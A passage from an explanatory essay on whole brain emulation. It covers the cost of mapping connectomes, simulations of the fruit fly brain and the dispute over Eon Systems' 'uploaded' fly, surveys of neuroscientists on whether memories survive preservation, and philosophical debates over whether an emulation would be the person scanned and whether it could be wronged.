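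Schons multiplies the mouse figure by a thousand to estimate that the first human brain would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. His multiplier roughly follows the number of neurons, but imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. On the Wellcome Trust's assumptions, 10,000 electron microscopes would need 27 years to image one.

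### Running the map

To make a connectome run, modellers have to decide what each neuron does with its inputs. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried this with the female fly's brain and very little else. They used "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which are among the simplest that still produce spikes. Each has a voltage v and an input g, which change over time as follows:

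dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards rest, plus whatever input is arriving, over a time T of 20 milliseconds. In the second, the input fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets, and 1.8 milliseconds later it changes the input of every neuron it connects to. Each synapse between the two cells adds 0.275 millivolts to that input if the sending neuron excites its targets, or subtracts 0.275 millivolts if it inhibits them. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

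The 0.275 was the only value the team was free to set. The number of synapses came from the map. Software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and the team inferred from that whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The remaining values came from earlier research.

The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation, but in only one of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. The response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring. This is the paper's best evidence that a connectome contains usable information about behaviour.

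Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were correct. Most of these came from one experiment, in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but because only 14 had any effect, always predicting "no" would have been right about 87%. Its positive predictions were still much better than chance, since a random choice of 11 types would have included only one or two that worked. Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% when this experiment is excluded.

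Some of the model's mistakes show what the map lacks. One type of neuron, Phantom, lifts the proboscis in real flies but not in the model. The researchers think it works by silencing another neuron that normally holds the circuit back. In the model every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so silencing that neuron changes nothing. The model also got a second type, Usnea, wrong. When the team blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides (signalling molecules that can act well beyond a single synapse), the flies behaved as though Usnea were switched off. Electron microscope images do not show which neurons are active at rest, and they show very little about neuropeptides.

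Jain and Lichtman add that dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit works without leaving any visible mark on its structure. Besides receptors and synaptic strengths, the images leave out most ion channels, the pores that set how easily a neuron fires. Fluorescent labels could supply some of the missing chemistry. Jain and Lichtman hope AI could estimate the rest by learning from tissue that researchers have both recorded and mapped.

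Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain, taking about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain time. But the team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and given each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, describes a much more detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex at rest on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Both simulations show what the machines can handle, but neither copies a particular brain, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse or human brain.

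### The Eon fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to brush dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) followed two days later and is much more modest. The team had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Touching virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the connectome. The software then converts the firing of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, into instructions to turn, speed up,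 groom or feed. The body carries these out, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon Systems used a handful and manually set how strongly each one should affect the body. Separate controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. The company compares this approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. It also included a model of the fly's visual system, but describes that model's activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does.

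Andregg wrote that the fly has "91% behavior accuracy". The number almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions about individual neurons and two simple reflexes in a brain without a body. Eon Systems gives no score for how closely the animal in the video resembles a living fly.

The simulated fly cannot learn because the strength of each connection is a constant in its equations. Andregg acknowledges that it cannot form long-term memories. Eon Systems adds that hunger, arousal and hormones are mostly missing too, so the fly responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten. An emulation of a person with these gaps could not remember anything that happened after the scan.

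Neuroscientists objected quickly. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint on a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly body. They trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the hybrid walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon did it. Shiu partly agreed, and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" as better names.

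The sphinx shows that the walking in Eon's video is not evidence that the brain model is accurate. It does not undermine the earlier work on feeding, where shuffling the connections did break the circuit. Eon could answer much of the criticism by running the same control on the complete fly, shuffling the connections and leaving everything else unchanged. If the shuffled fly still groomed and fed at the right times, the connectome would be contributing little to those behaviors.

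The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is a more telling criticism in one respect, because the foundation wants brain emulation to succeed. It points out that the virtual world gives the fly only one sensible thing to do at a time, so nobody can tell whether the brain model is choosing what the fly does. It proposes judging an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living animal's, including when the animal is idle. This is the right test for anyone who cares about thoughts and memories, because they can differ greatly between two animals that behave alike. The test is also very hard to carry out, because nobody has recorded every neuron in an adult fly.

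Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and no one has mapped its connectome yet.

### What neuroscientists expect

Flies of the same species share instincts such as feeding and grooming, but a person's memories are their own. The value of destructive scanning to the person scanned depends on whether those memories can be read from the brain's structure. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about this. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain stores memories, and the other 279 had presented at a large computational neuroscience conference.

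About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. They were more divided on whether a specific memory could in principle be read from a static snapshot of a brain detailed down to individual molecules, with 45.6% agreeing and 32.1% disagreeing. From a list of extra information that might be necessary, respondents most often chose recordings of changing activity (46.5%).

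Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. Their median was 40% that such a brain could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories if the modellers had only general knowledge of how the species' neurons behave, and 62% if the modellers also had recordings from the same brain while it was alive. The first two figures are oddly close, since recovering a few memories ought to be much easier than reproducing all of them. Perhaps many respondents think that structure either holds memories or does not, with little in between.

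The 41% median is also far from most respondents' answers, which clustered around 10% and around 75%. One group thinks a preserved brain very probably retains memories, and another thinks it very probably does not. Telling a dying patient "about 40%" would summarize this disagreement poorly. Memory researchers gave a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, but only 33 of them answered, so the difference could be chance.

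The median respondent expected an emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. Respondents answered in autumn 2024, before some of the tracing advances that have made mapping cheaper. Schons is far more optimistic and suggests the late 2040s for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says he could be off by 20 to 50 years, which puts the late end of his range close to 2100.

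A survey like this can show what scientists believe and how much they disagree, but not whether memories survive preservation. Nobody has decoded a memory from a preserved brain, so no expert has been able to check their answers. Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the others replied, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain preservation were overrepresented. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies. Their questions look fair and the data are public, so this conflict of interest is a reason to read the wording closely but not to dismiss the results.

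### Emulation as a route to human-like AI

Andregg's larger ambition concerns AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive and worries that a few laboratories will build opaque systems while everyone else hopes they turn out well. He argues that a person running as software would keep their own values and relationships, and could think fast enough to keep up with AI, since transistors are about a billion times faster than neurons.

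The speed advantage is hypothetical for now. The Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than a brain, mostly because its chips had to wait for signals from one another. Better hardware should improve that. The shortage of data is a more serious problem. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues argue that it limits existing models far more than a lack of computing power does, and that mapping a brain and recording its activity will not progress at the same pace. A laboratory can take as long as it likes to map dead tissue, but the best recordings of living animals so far cover about half the neurons of a worm and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, often too slowly to catch individual spikes. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods manage about 20 million a second,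 in mice.

Recordings alone would not settle the matter even if there were more of them, because many different settings of a model can reproduce the same activity. Researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and see what follows, which they can do throughout a fly but not throughout a person. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules that connect structure to activity in small animals and then applying them to human tissue. One project has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then mapped the same animal's brain. It has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Whether rules learned from a fish would hold for a human cortex is anyone's guess. (Shiu, one of the report's five authors, holds equity in Eon, though that would be a motive for playing these problems down, and the report does not.)

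The other objection is that AI will reach human level before emulation does. AI has advanced without a map of any brain, while the optimistic date for a human emulation is two decades away. Schons took up the subject because he hoped emulation would make AI safer, but says he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates two questions that enthusiasts often treat as one: when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, and whether its arrival would matter. On current evidence, emulation will arrive too late to be the way anyone builds human-level AI.

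The best reply is that AI could speed up emulation. PATHFINDER, for example, targeted what had been by far the largest cost. Schons doubts that such gains will spread through the whole pipeline, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how quickly tissue can be fixed, stained and imaged. His argument is strongest for the next decade and weaker for the period after superintelligence, which might find methods nobody has thought of. In that case, however, emulation would be a product of advanced AI rather than a route to it.

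Marblestone and Payne propose a more modest project than copying a person. They want to map the deep circuits that reward mammals for bonding, parenting and play, in the hope that AI developers could borrow the design. Their five species include the prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, and the naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. The project could produce results within years and needs no human brain. But reward circuits depend heavily on dopamine and similar chemicals, which a plain wiring map mostly leaves out, so the plan relies on newer methods that label molecules as well as trace fibres. Even with a complete map, someone would still have to work out which features of a vole's brain make it form lasting pairs, and whether those features would be useful in a language model.

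Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps in each one. This is hardly a drawback for building human-like AI, but it matters far more to someone who agrees to destructive scanning in the hope of living on, since a generic emulation could run well without any of that person's memories.

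## Whether the emulation would be the person who was scanned

An emulation built mostly from other people's data would have little claim to be the patient whose brain was scanned. The question is harder if the emulation works as its builders hope, and starts up with the patient's memories, character and unfinished plans and says that it is the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be right, even when they agree on all the facts about the brain and the program.

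In *The unimportance of identity*, Derek Parfit distinguishes qualitative identity from numerical identity. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two things rather than one. A perfect emulation would be exactly like the patient mentally. The question of personal identity is whether it would also be the same person, so that the patient falls asleep in a clinic and wakes up in a computer. The debate assumes that the emulation is conscious, because otherwise no one would wake up in the computer.

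### Theories of survival

On the psychological view, a person survives as whoever is psychologically continuous with them, meaning that the later person's memories, intentions and character depend causally on the earlier person's. Requiring direct memory would be too strict, as the philosopher Thomas Reid showed in 1785 with the story of an officer who forgets his boyhood. An eighty-year-old who has forgotten being ten may still remember being forty, and at forty have remembered being ten. Overlapping links like these are enough for the person to survive.

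In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a scanner on Earth that destroys a traveller's brain and body and beams a blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds an organic replica. If psychological continuity, however it is caused, is enough to make the replica the same person, the traveller has arrived on Mars. A destructive brain scan followed by an emulation has the same structure, except that the replica is a program.

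The view that psychological continuity preserves identity runs into a problem if the machine on Mars builds two replicas. Both are psychologically continuous with the traveller, but they cannot both be the traveller, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. The usual fix is a rule against branching, under which continuity preserves a person only if it leads to a single successor.

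In *The Human Animal* (1997), Eric Olson defends the biological view that people are human organisms and last as long as the organism lives, whatever happens to their memories. In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, he argues that nobody could point to a computer and say that it was once a microscopic embryo. A scan may leave the organism unharmed, damage it or destroy it, but does not move it anywhere.

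A third view ties a person to their brain rather than to their whole body. If surgeons removed everything except the brain and kept it working, so that the patient's mental life continued, it would be hard to deny that the patient still existed. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls this view the narrow mental view and thinks it is probably the standard one. It requires later mental states to come from earlier ones through the same continuing "mental hardware", which is a brain today but might not have to stay biological.

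Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, as long as the relation is close enough. Branching identity instead allows a person to split into several descendants, none with a better claim than the others to be the original. Michael Cerullo defended this view in 2015, as did Wiley and Koene in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015). It avoids arbitrary rules about copies, but "the same person" no longer obeys the ordinary logic of identity, since each descendant is the same person as the original, yet they are different people from each other.

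Parfit came to think that people have reason to care about relation R rather than identity. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) describes relation R as psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever the cause. It can hold between one person and two successors, and it can be stronger or weaker. Parfit (1987) imagines a new scanner that leaves him alive on Earth, where he learns that he is about to die. His replica promises to look after his children and write the book he has planned. Parfit thinks he should regard this as "about as good as ordinary survival", even though he and the replica are two people.

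### Four cases

The differences between the views are clearest when each is applied to the same four cases. In the first, a destructive scan leads to one emulation. In the second, the scan leaves the original alive beside the emulation. In the third, the scan destroys the original and the operators run two emulations. In the fourth, a finer-grained version of Moravec's surgery, tiny devices replace all the neurons, one at a time. Only the first and third cases follow from methods that laboratories are developing.

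| View | Destructive scan, one emulation | Scan that spares the original | Destructive scan, two emulations | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, no branching | survives as the emulation | strictly, survives as neither | survives as neither | survives |
| Closest continuer | survives as the emulation | survives in the original body | a tie, usually read as neither | survives |
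| Same continuing brain | dies | survives in the original body | dies | survives if it is slow enough |
| Biological organism | dies | survives in the original body | dies | survives while the rest of the body lives |
| Branching identity | survives as the emulation | survives as both | survives as both | survives |
| Relation R (what matters, not identity) | about as good as survival | what matters continues in both | what matters continues in both | as good as survival |

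The table shows that under a strict rule against branching, even a harmless scan kills the patient, which looks absurd. The scan leaves two successors, and the rule allows only one. Olson points out that if Martians were scanning his brain now and building a digital replica, he would cease to exist in mid-sentence without anyone noticing. Giving priority to the person in the original body would avoid this result, but the only reason to do so is that this person is made of the same living matter, which is unimportant on any theory that lets people survive as software.

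Software makes this problem worse than Parfit's machine did, because whoever holds the scan file could start a second emulation years after the first. On the simplest version of the rule, the patient would then stop existing, even though nobody had touched the computer running them.

### Chalmers's two arguments

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers gives one argument for optimism about destructive scanning and one for pessimism, and finds both persuasive. The pessimistic argument begins with a scan that spares the original. In this scenario, a machine copies Dave into a computer without harming him, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave.

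1. When the scan spares the original, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan spares the original, DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. So when the scan destroys the original, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise rests on how people would treat the pair. Dave's house and friends seem to be BioDave's, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave. The second premise rests on the machine making DigiDave the same way in both cases.

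Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact, so that the original, BioDave, lives on alongside the emulation, DigiDave. One argument against surviving a destructive scan has two premises. The first is that DigiDave is not Dave in this case, and the second is that if he is not Dave here, he would not be Dave if the scan destroyed the brain. Anyone who thinks Dave would survive a destructive scan has to reject one of these premises. Closest-continuer theorists reject the second, since they hold that DigiDave is Dave's closest continuer only when BioDave is gone. Others reject the first and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave lives. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so the two would have to be identical to each other, although they have different bodies and thoughts. Chalmers thinks those who believe Dave survives do best to treat the scan as a case of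 fission, like Parfit's example of a brain whose two halves go on working in separate bodies. Dave then survives as both without being strictly identical to either, which leaves open which of them would own his house.

The optimistic argument begins with a case of gradual replacement, in which surgeons swap 1% of Dave's brain each month for a silicon circuit that does the same job. Dave₁ is the patient after one month, and Dave₁₀₀, after 100 months, has no biological brain left.

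1. At every stage, the patient after the next replacement is the same person as the patient before it.
2. If that is true at every stage, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave survives gradual replacement.
4. If Dave survives gradual replacement, he also survives having his whole brain uploaded at once.
5. So Dave survives instant, destructive uploading.

Denying the first step means that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person's existence. If surgeons replaced one neuron at a time, a critic would have to say that losing a single neuron can be fatal, yet people lose neurons all the time. A critic could say instead that Dave survives to a lesser and lesser degree, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in everyone's brain might be slowly killing them too. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout, and that an unbroken stream of consciousness would be very strong evidence that one person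 had lived through the whole procedure.

The fourth step speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds would be different. An instant swap is the limit of this series. Critics can reply that an instant swap is different because it lacks the intermediate stages that preserve identity. A ship whose owners replace its planks over many years remains their ship, whereas an exact copy built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers regards this as the pessimist's best reply. He leans towards optimism, but says he would hesitate before having a destructive scan, and he is confident only that the gradual method is the safest.

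This argument is less helpful than it may seem to someone thinking of having their brain preserved. It is persuasive because the patient stays conscious while the parts change, but a preserved patient goes through no such intermediate stages. Their brain stops, and a computer starts up years or decades later. For them, the argument therefore depends entirely on its fourth step, which is also its weakest.

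### Whether destroying the original can make a difference

Many people reject destructive scanning because they think killing someone cannot turn their copy into them. Suppose an emulation is running in a data centre while the patient is still alive in a hospital. The patient dies at noon, and nothing in the data centre changes. If the emulation was somebody else before noon, it is very hard to see how the patient's death could make it the patient.

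Closest-continuer theorists can answer that some facts about a thing depend on events elsewhere. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies abroad, even if she does not know it. But survival seems to be a different kind of fact. It bears on whether a person has reason to dread a future pain as their own, and a death in another building does not seem able to settle that. The thought that survival cannot depend on events elsewhere is correct, and it counts heavily against closest-continuer theories.

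The emulation's relation to the patient is the same whether or not the patient survives the scan, so the emulation either continues the patient from the moment it starts or never does. This does not show that a destructive scan kills the patient. Believers in branching identity and followers of Parfit hold that the emulation continues the patient from the start. On their view, destroying the brain leaves one successor instead of two, but does not change the emulation's status.

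The possibility of making a copy while the original lives is also not an objection to scanning in particular. Wiley and Koene point out that the devices used in gradual replacement could likewise leave the living brain unharmed, taking over none of its work and assembling a duplicate beside it. Anyone who thinks that possible duplicates rule out survival would have to reject both methods.

If the emulation already continues a patient who survived the scan, the optimist's view has the uncomfortable consequence that the patient's own death an hour later might seem a small matter. Some defenders of emulation reply that the patient and the emulation immediately become distinct people, so ending either one is a death. Others, including Kenneth Hayworth, who judged the brain preservation prizes, think a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting one of the two could be permissible as long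 as the memories survive. The first position is much easier to believe. It also explains why a patient might survive a destructive scan even though killing them after a harmless scan would be murder, since a destructive scan leaves nobody living apart from the emulation.

### Whether a person can jump into a computer

In a 2012 paper that Wiley and Koene quote, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that a person who uploads would have to move from brain to computer in an instant, without crossing the space between, a motion they call "oddly discontinuous". They also argue that uploading would leave a gap in the person's existence, and that material things cannot have such gaps.

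One answer is that some things can jump from one place to another without passing through the space between. A university can move to another town on the day its governors sign the order, and a company can copy a database to a new server and delete the old one without anybody thinking the database has been destroyed. Wiley and Koene go further and think that minds have no location, and are only associated with the brains that produce them. They add that gradual replacement is also discontinuous, because each device sits perhaps 10 to 100 micrometres from the centre of the neuron it replaces. They estimate that these jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres across a whole brain. The total is weak support for their argument, since no single thing travels that distance, but they are right that gradual replacement involves jumps.

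The comparison with universities and databases persuades only someone who already thinks that a person is the same sort of thing as they are. Olson thinks that a person is a material object, and that a material object must always keep some of the matter it had a moment before. An animal can replace all its atoms over the years, but not all at once. On his view, this is why nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, or a person to a computer by sending the information in their brain. Olson's objection does not depend on gaps, so the preserved patient cannot avoid it by pointing out that their brain was in a freezer the whole time.

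Some enthusiasts reply that a person is a pattern, so two emulations would be one person, just as two volumes can be the same novel. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading can work only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort, and *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* bases a theory of identity on the distinction between a type (the novel) and its tokens (the printed copies). Olson objects that patterns don't do anything. A person falls asleep and wakes up, but the pattern of words in *Moby-Dick* never changes. Hardly anyone could also accept that the destruction of their own body shouldn't trouble them while another copy exists, as the view implies, just because burning one paperback doesn't destroy Melville's book.

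Olson thinks the best defence of uploading is the idea that things have parts in time as well as in space. On this view, a person's childhood is a part of them, just as their nose is. If a scan produces two emulations, there were two people all along who shared their earlier lives, like railway lines that run on the same track before they diverge. Each person is made up of earlier biological stages and later digital ones, so nothing has to move from the brain to the computer.

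On this theory, whether those stages belong to one person depends partly on whether the patient has reason to care about the emulation as they care about themselves. Olson tests this by imagining kidnappers who will copy his brain harmlessly and then torture either the copy or the man in his body, and who let him choose which beforehand. If scanning preserved everything that matters, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the copy, even if he were completely selfish. Most readers will probably share that preference, but it may not be good evidence, because people have never had to care about a second successor and, as Parfit argued, strong convictions about identity can be false. Olson says he is not very confident here.

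### Why the method of scanning might matter

On the psychological view, branching identity and relation R, what matters is how much of the patient's mind reaches the emulation and whether the emulation's mental states depend causally on the patient's. It makes no difference whether a diamond knife, an ion beam or a swarm of tiny machines collected the data. The scanning method matters only to people who think that the same brain or organism has to continue.

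Wiley and Koene argue that people cannot consistently accept gradual replacement and reject scanning. (Keith Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation and Randal Koene founded Carboncopies, so both would like scanning to work.) They suppose that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and compare each with an imaginary procedure that replaces every neuron at once. This instant replacement differs from scanning only in how far the new brain is from the old one, and they argue that a few metres can hardly determine whether the patient survives. It differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing a million neurons a second would take about a day, and replacing 10,000 a second about 100 days. If patients survive the slow version but not the instant one, there must be some speed at which they start to die, or some range of speeds in which they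 half survive. Wiley and Koene find both ideas arbitrary, so they conclude that either both methods preserve the person or neither does.

The lack of a clear cut-off between two things is usually weak evidence that they are the same. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, yet a heap is different from a single grain. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a heap and a grain differ, whereas people dispute whether fast and slow replacement differ. Their answer is fair until someone offers an independent reason to think that speed matters.

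In Weber's example, a car remains the same car if a garage replaces its worn parts over twenty years, but not if mechanics throw away every part in one afternoon and assemble the same model from new ones. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier state brings about its own later state. During slow replacement, the old parts contribute most to the next state, and each new part has time to become one of the old ones.

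Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 equal parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to settle in. If a workshop replaces r parts in each unit of time, then after the first few steps 3r parts are still new, and old parts do (100 − 3r)% of the work. Old parts do 97% of the work when r is 1, 85% when r is 5 and 70% when r is 10. If the workshop replaces all 100 parts at once, old parts do none of it. Scanning a brain is like replacing all the parts at once, because no part of the new machine ever belonged to the old brain. Weber concludes that a person could reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

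*Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* (2014) also argues that recording a brain's structure and rebuilding it elsewhere would not preserve the person's identity. It holds that identity requires mostly immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states, and that such methods rely too heavily on one thing acting on another. The chapter rejects the idea that a procedure fails merely because it is destructive, and recommends replacing the brain step by step, in parts so small that none has any psychologically relevant structure.

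These arguments undermine Wiley and Koene's claim that the choice between methods is a fallacy, but they don't prove that scanning kills. Weber stipulates how long a replacement takes to become part of a person, and nobody knows how to measure when a silicon neuron has done so. More importantly, the argument assumes that a person needs the same continuing hardware, which a follower of Parfit denies. The equivalence claim also covers only scanning that ends in a physical replica of the brain. The emulations that laboratories are working towards would be software on ordinary computers, which is even further from anything a patient now calls their brain.

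### What people believe

The best evidence of what philosophers think concerns Parfit's machine, not brain scans. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives and 31% that the traveller dies. Among those who favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 67% chose survival and 22% death, while among those who favoured a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% death. In a later survey published in 2023, more chose death (40.1%) than survival (35.2%). Parfit's replica is made of flesh, so presumably fewer philosophers would say that a traveller survives as a program.

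People who work in preservation are far more optimistic. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in the field, 22 of whom replied out of 46 invited. Respondents imagined the best possible emulation of themselves and judged whether it would be a genuine revival with continuous experience. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, three leaned that way, five thought or leaned towards the opposite, and one was unsure. That puts 73% on the optimistic side, but with only 22 answers, even a random sample would leave the figure uncertain by nearly 20 points either way. This sample was not random, since the organisers recruited through a conference and their own contacts. People who doubt that revival is possible also seldom take up the work. An earlier survey of people interested in cryonics found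 them about evenly split on whether an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

These surveys show how much disagreement a patient should expect, but they can't establish whether the patient would wake up as the emulation. Asking the emulation wouldn't help either. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would go on expressing enthusiasm, while one of a sceptic would be dismayed to learn what it was running on. Either reaction would show how accurate the copy is, but not whether the original survived.

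Chalmers predicts that if gradual replacement becomes common, most people will accept it as survival, because friends who have undergone it will say that everything feels the same. He is probably right about what people would believe. But perfect replacements would say the same thing even if the procedure had killed the originals, so these reports wouldn't show whether the originals had survived.

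Belief could settle whether the emulation would be the person who was scanned only if societies create identity, a possibility that Bamford and Danaher (2017) raise in discussing uploading in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*. A society can decide who inherits a dying patient's house, but it is harder to see how it could decide whether the patient has any further experiences.

### What each view implies for someone choosing a destructive scan

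Someone who accepts the biological view would not expect to survive a destructive scan. A preserved patient has already died by the time the scanning starts, and the emulation would be a new being with someone else's memories. The patient might still want it to exist, as people want their children or their books to outlast them. But they should not agree to the scan as a way of staying alive, and the scan would destroy the only thing a future doctor could conceivably revive.

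Someone who thinks they need the same continuing brain has even more reason to ask that it stay whole. Chalmers compares reactivating a preserved brain to waking from a long coma, and notes that people's views on identity may affect the instructions they should leave. Unfortunately, repairing the preserved cells, the method that best fits this view, is also the one practitioners trust least. In a survey by McKenzie and colleagues, respondents put the chance that repair would ever revive anyone preserved by 2025 at 23% on average, against 62% for emulation. These are guesses by people committed to the field, and both may be much too high, but the ranking means that a patient who insists on keeping their own brain may never be revived.

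On the psychological view, the scan could save the patient's life, provided that the emulation has their memories and character and only one copy ever runs. On branching identity, the patient could survive however many copies run, but each copy would be a continuation of the patient, so whatever happens to a copy happens to someone the patient became. If the emulation would be the patient, both the possible benefit and the possible harm to them are therefore greater. McKenzie and colleagues note that the danger of running on a system controlled by someone with bad intentions is more alarming to a person who thinks the emulation would be them.

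A follower of Parfit would ask how much of their psychology carries over to the emulation, and would not need to decide whether the scan is death. If most of it carries over, they would see the prospect as nearly as good as living on. If the emulation has their general temperament but few of their memories, they would see it as worth much less. Susan Blackmore goes further in *She won’t be me*, holding that each moment of consciousness brings a new, short-lived self, so there was never a lasting self for the scan to preserve or destroy.

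People who cannot decide between these views still have to choose whether to be scanned, and their circumstances matter as much as their philosophy. In his essay *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth imagines grandchildren who conclude that their grandparents died because they could not accept that people are physical machines. This is unfair to Olson, who rejects uploading because he thinks people are wholly physical. But Hayworth's worry has some force for patients with days to live. They lose little by trying a procedure they might survive, as long as they accept what could happen to the emulation if it is them. A healthy person would be risking decades of life on an argument that Chalmers leans towards accepting but would hesitate to trust.

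## Whether a brain emulation could be wronged

Suppose the biological view is right and the patient never wakes up. The program with the patient's memories might still be somebody, and its operators could then harm it by starting it up in pain, copying it without asking, or deleting it if funding runs out. So even people who don't expect to survive a scan have a reason to care what happens afterwards, because they are deciding whether to expose someone new to those dangers.

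Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use a common definition of moral status: a being has it if the being or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Most people think that kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas a museum protects a painting for the sake of the people who love it.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza set out the main candidates in their 2015 paper *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Utilitarians point to the capacity for pleasure and pain. Followers of Kant point to rational capacities, such as the ability to reason, plan a life and answer for one's actions, which are central to most accounts of personhood. Other accounts add social relationships. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly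 on moral status, so being made of silicon could not by itself disqualify a being.

Agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, is another possible ground for saying an emulation could be wronged, and it may not require feeling. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that people can explain a goal-directed system's behaviour by its preferences without deciding whether it is conscious. If agency is enough, someone could wrong an emulation that felt nothing by thwarting its plans. Many people find this hard to accept, because nobody would be there to mind. Most of the argument about emulations therefore concerns consciousness, or whether it would feel like anything to be one.

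### Copying the mechanism as well as the talk

A chatbot's complaints of pain are very weak evidence that it is in pain. Its developers trained it on text in which people described their own pain, so it would probably produce such complaints whether or not it felt anything.

An emulation's complaint would have a different origin, because an emulation reproduces the brain's causal workings. If the patient said "that hurts" because certain neurons set off others, the emulation would say it because its digital neurons did the same. Whatever part consciousness played in producing the patient's words, something in the emulation would play that part too.

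An emulation is much harder to dismiss than a chatbot, but it may not be conscious. Consciousness might depend on detail too fine for the scan to capture, or on the physical material that carries out the process. The main theories of consciousness disagree about both.

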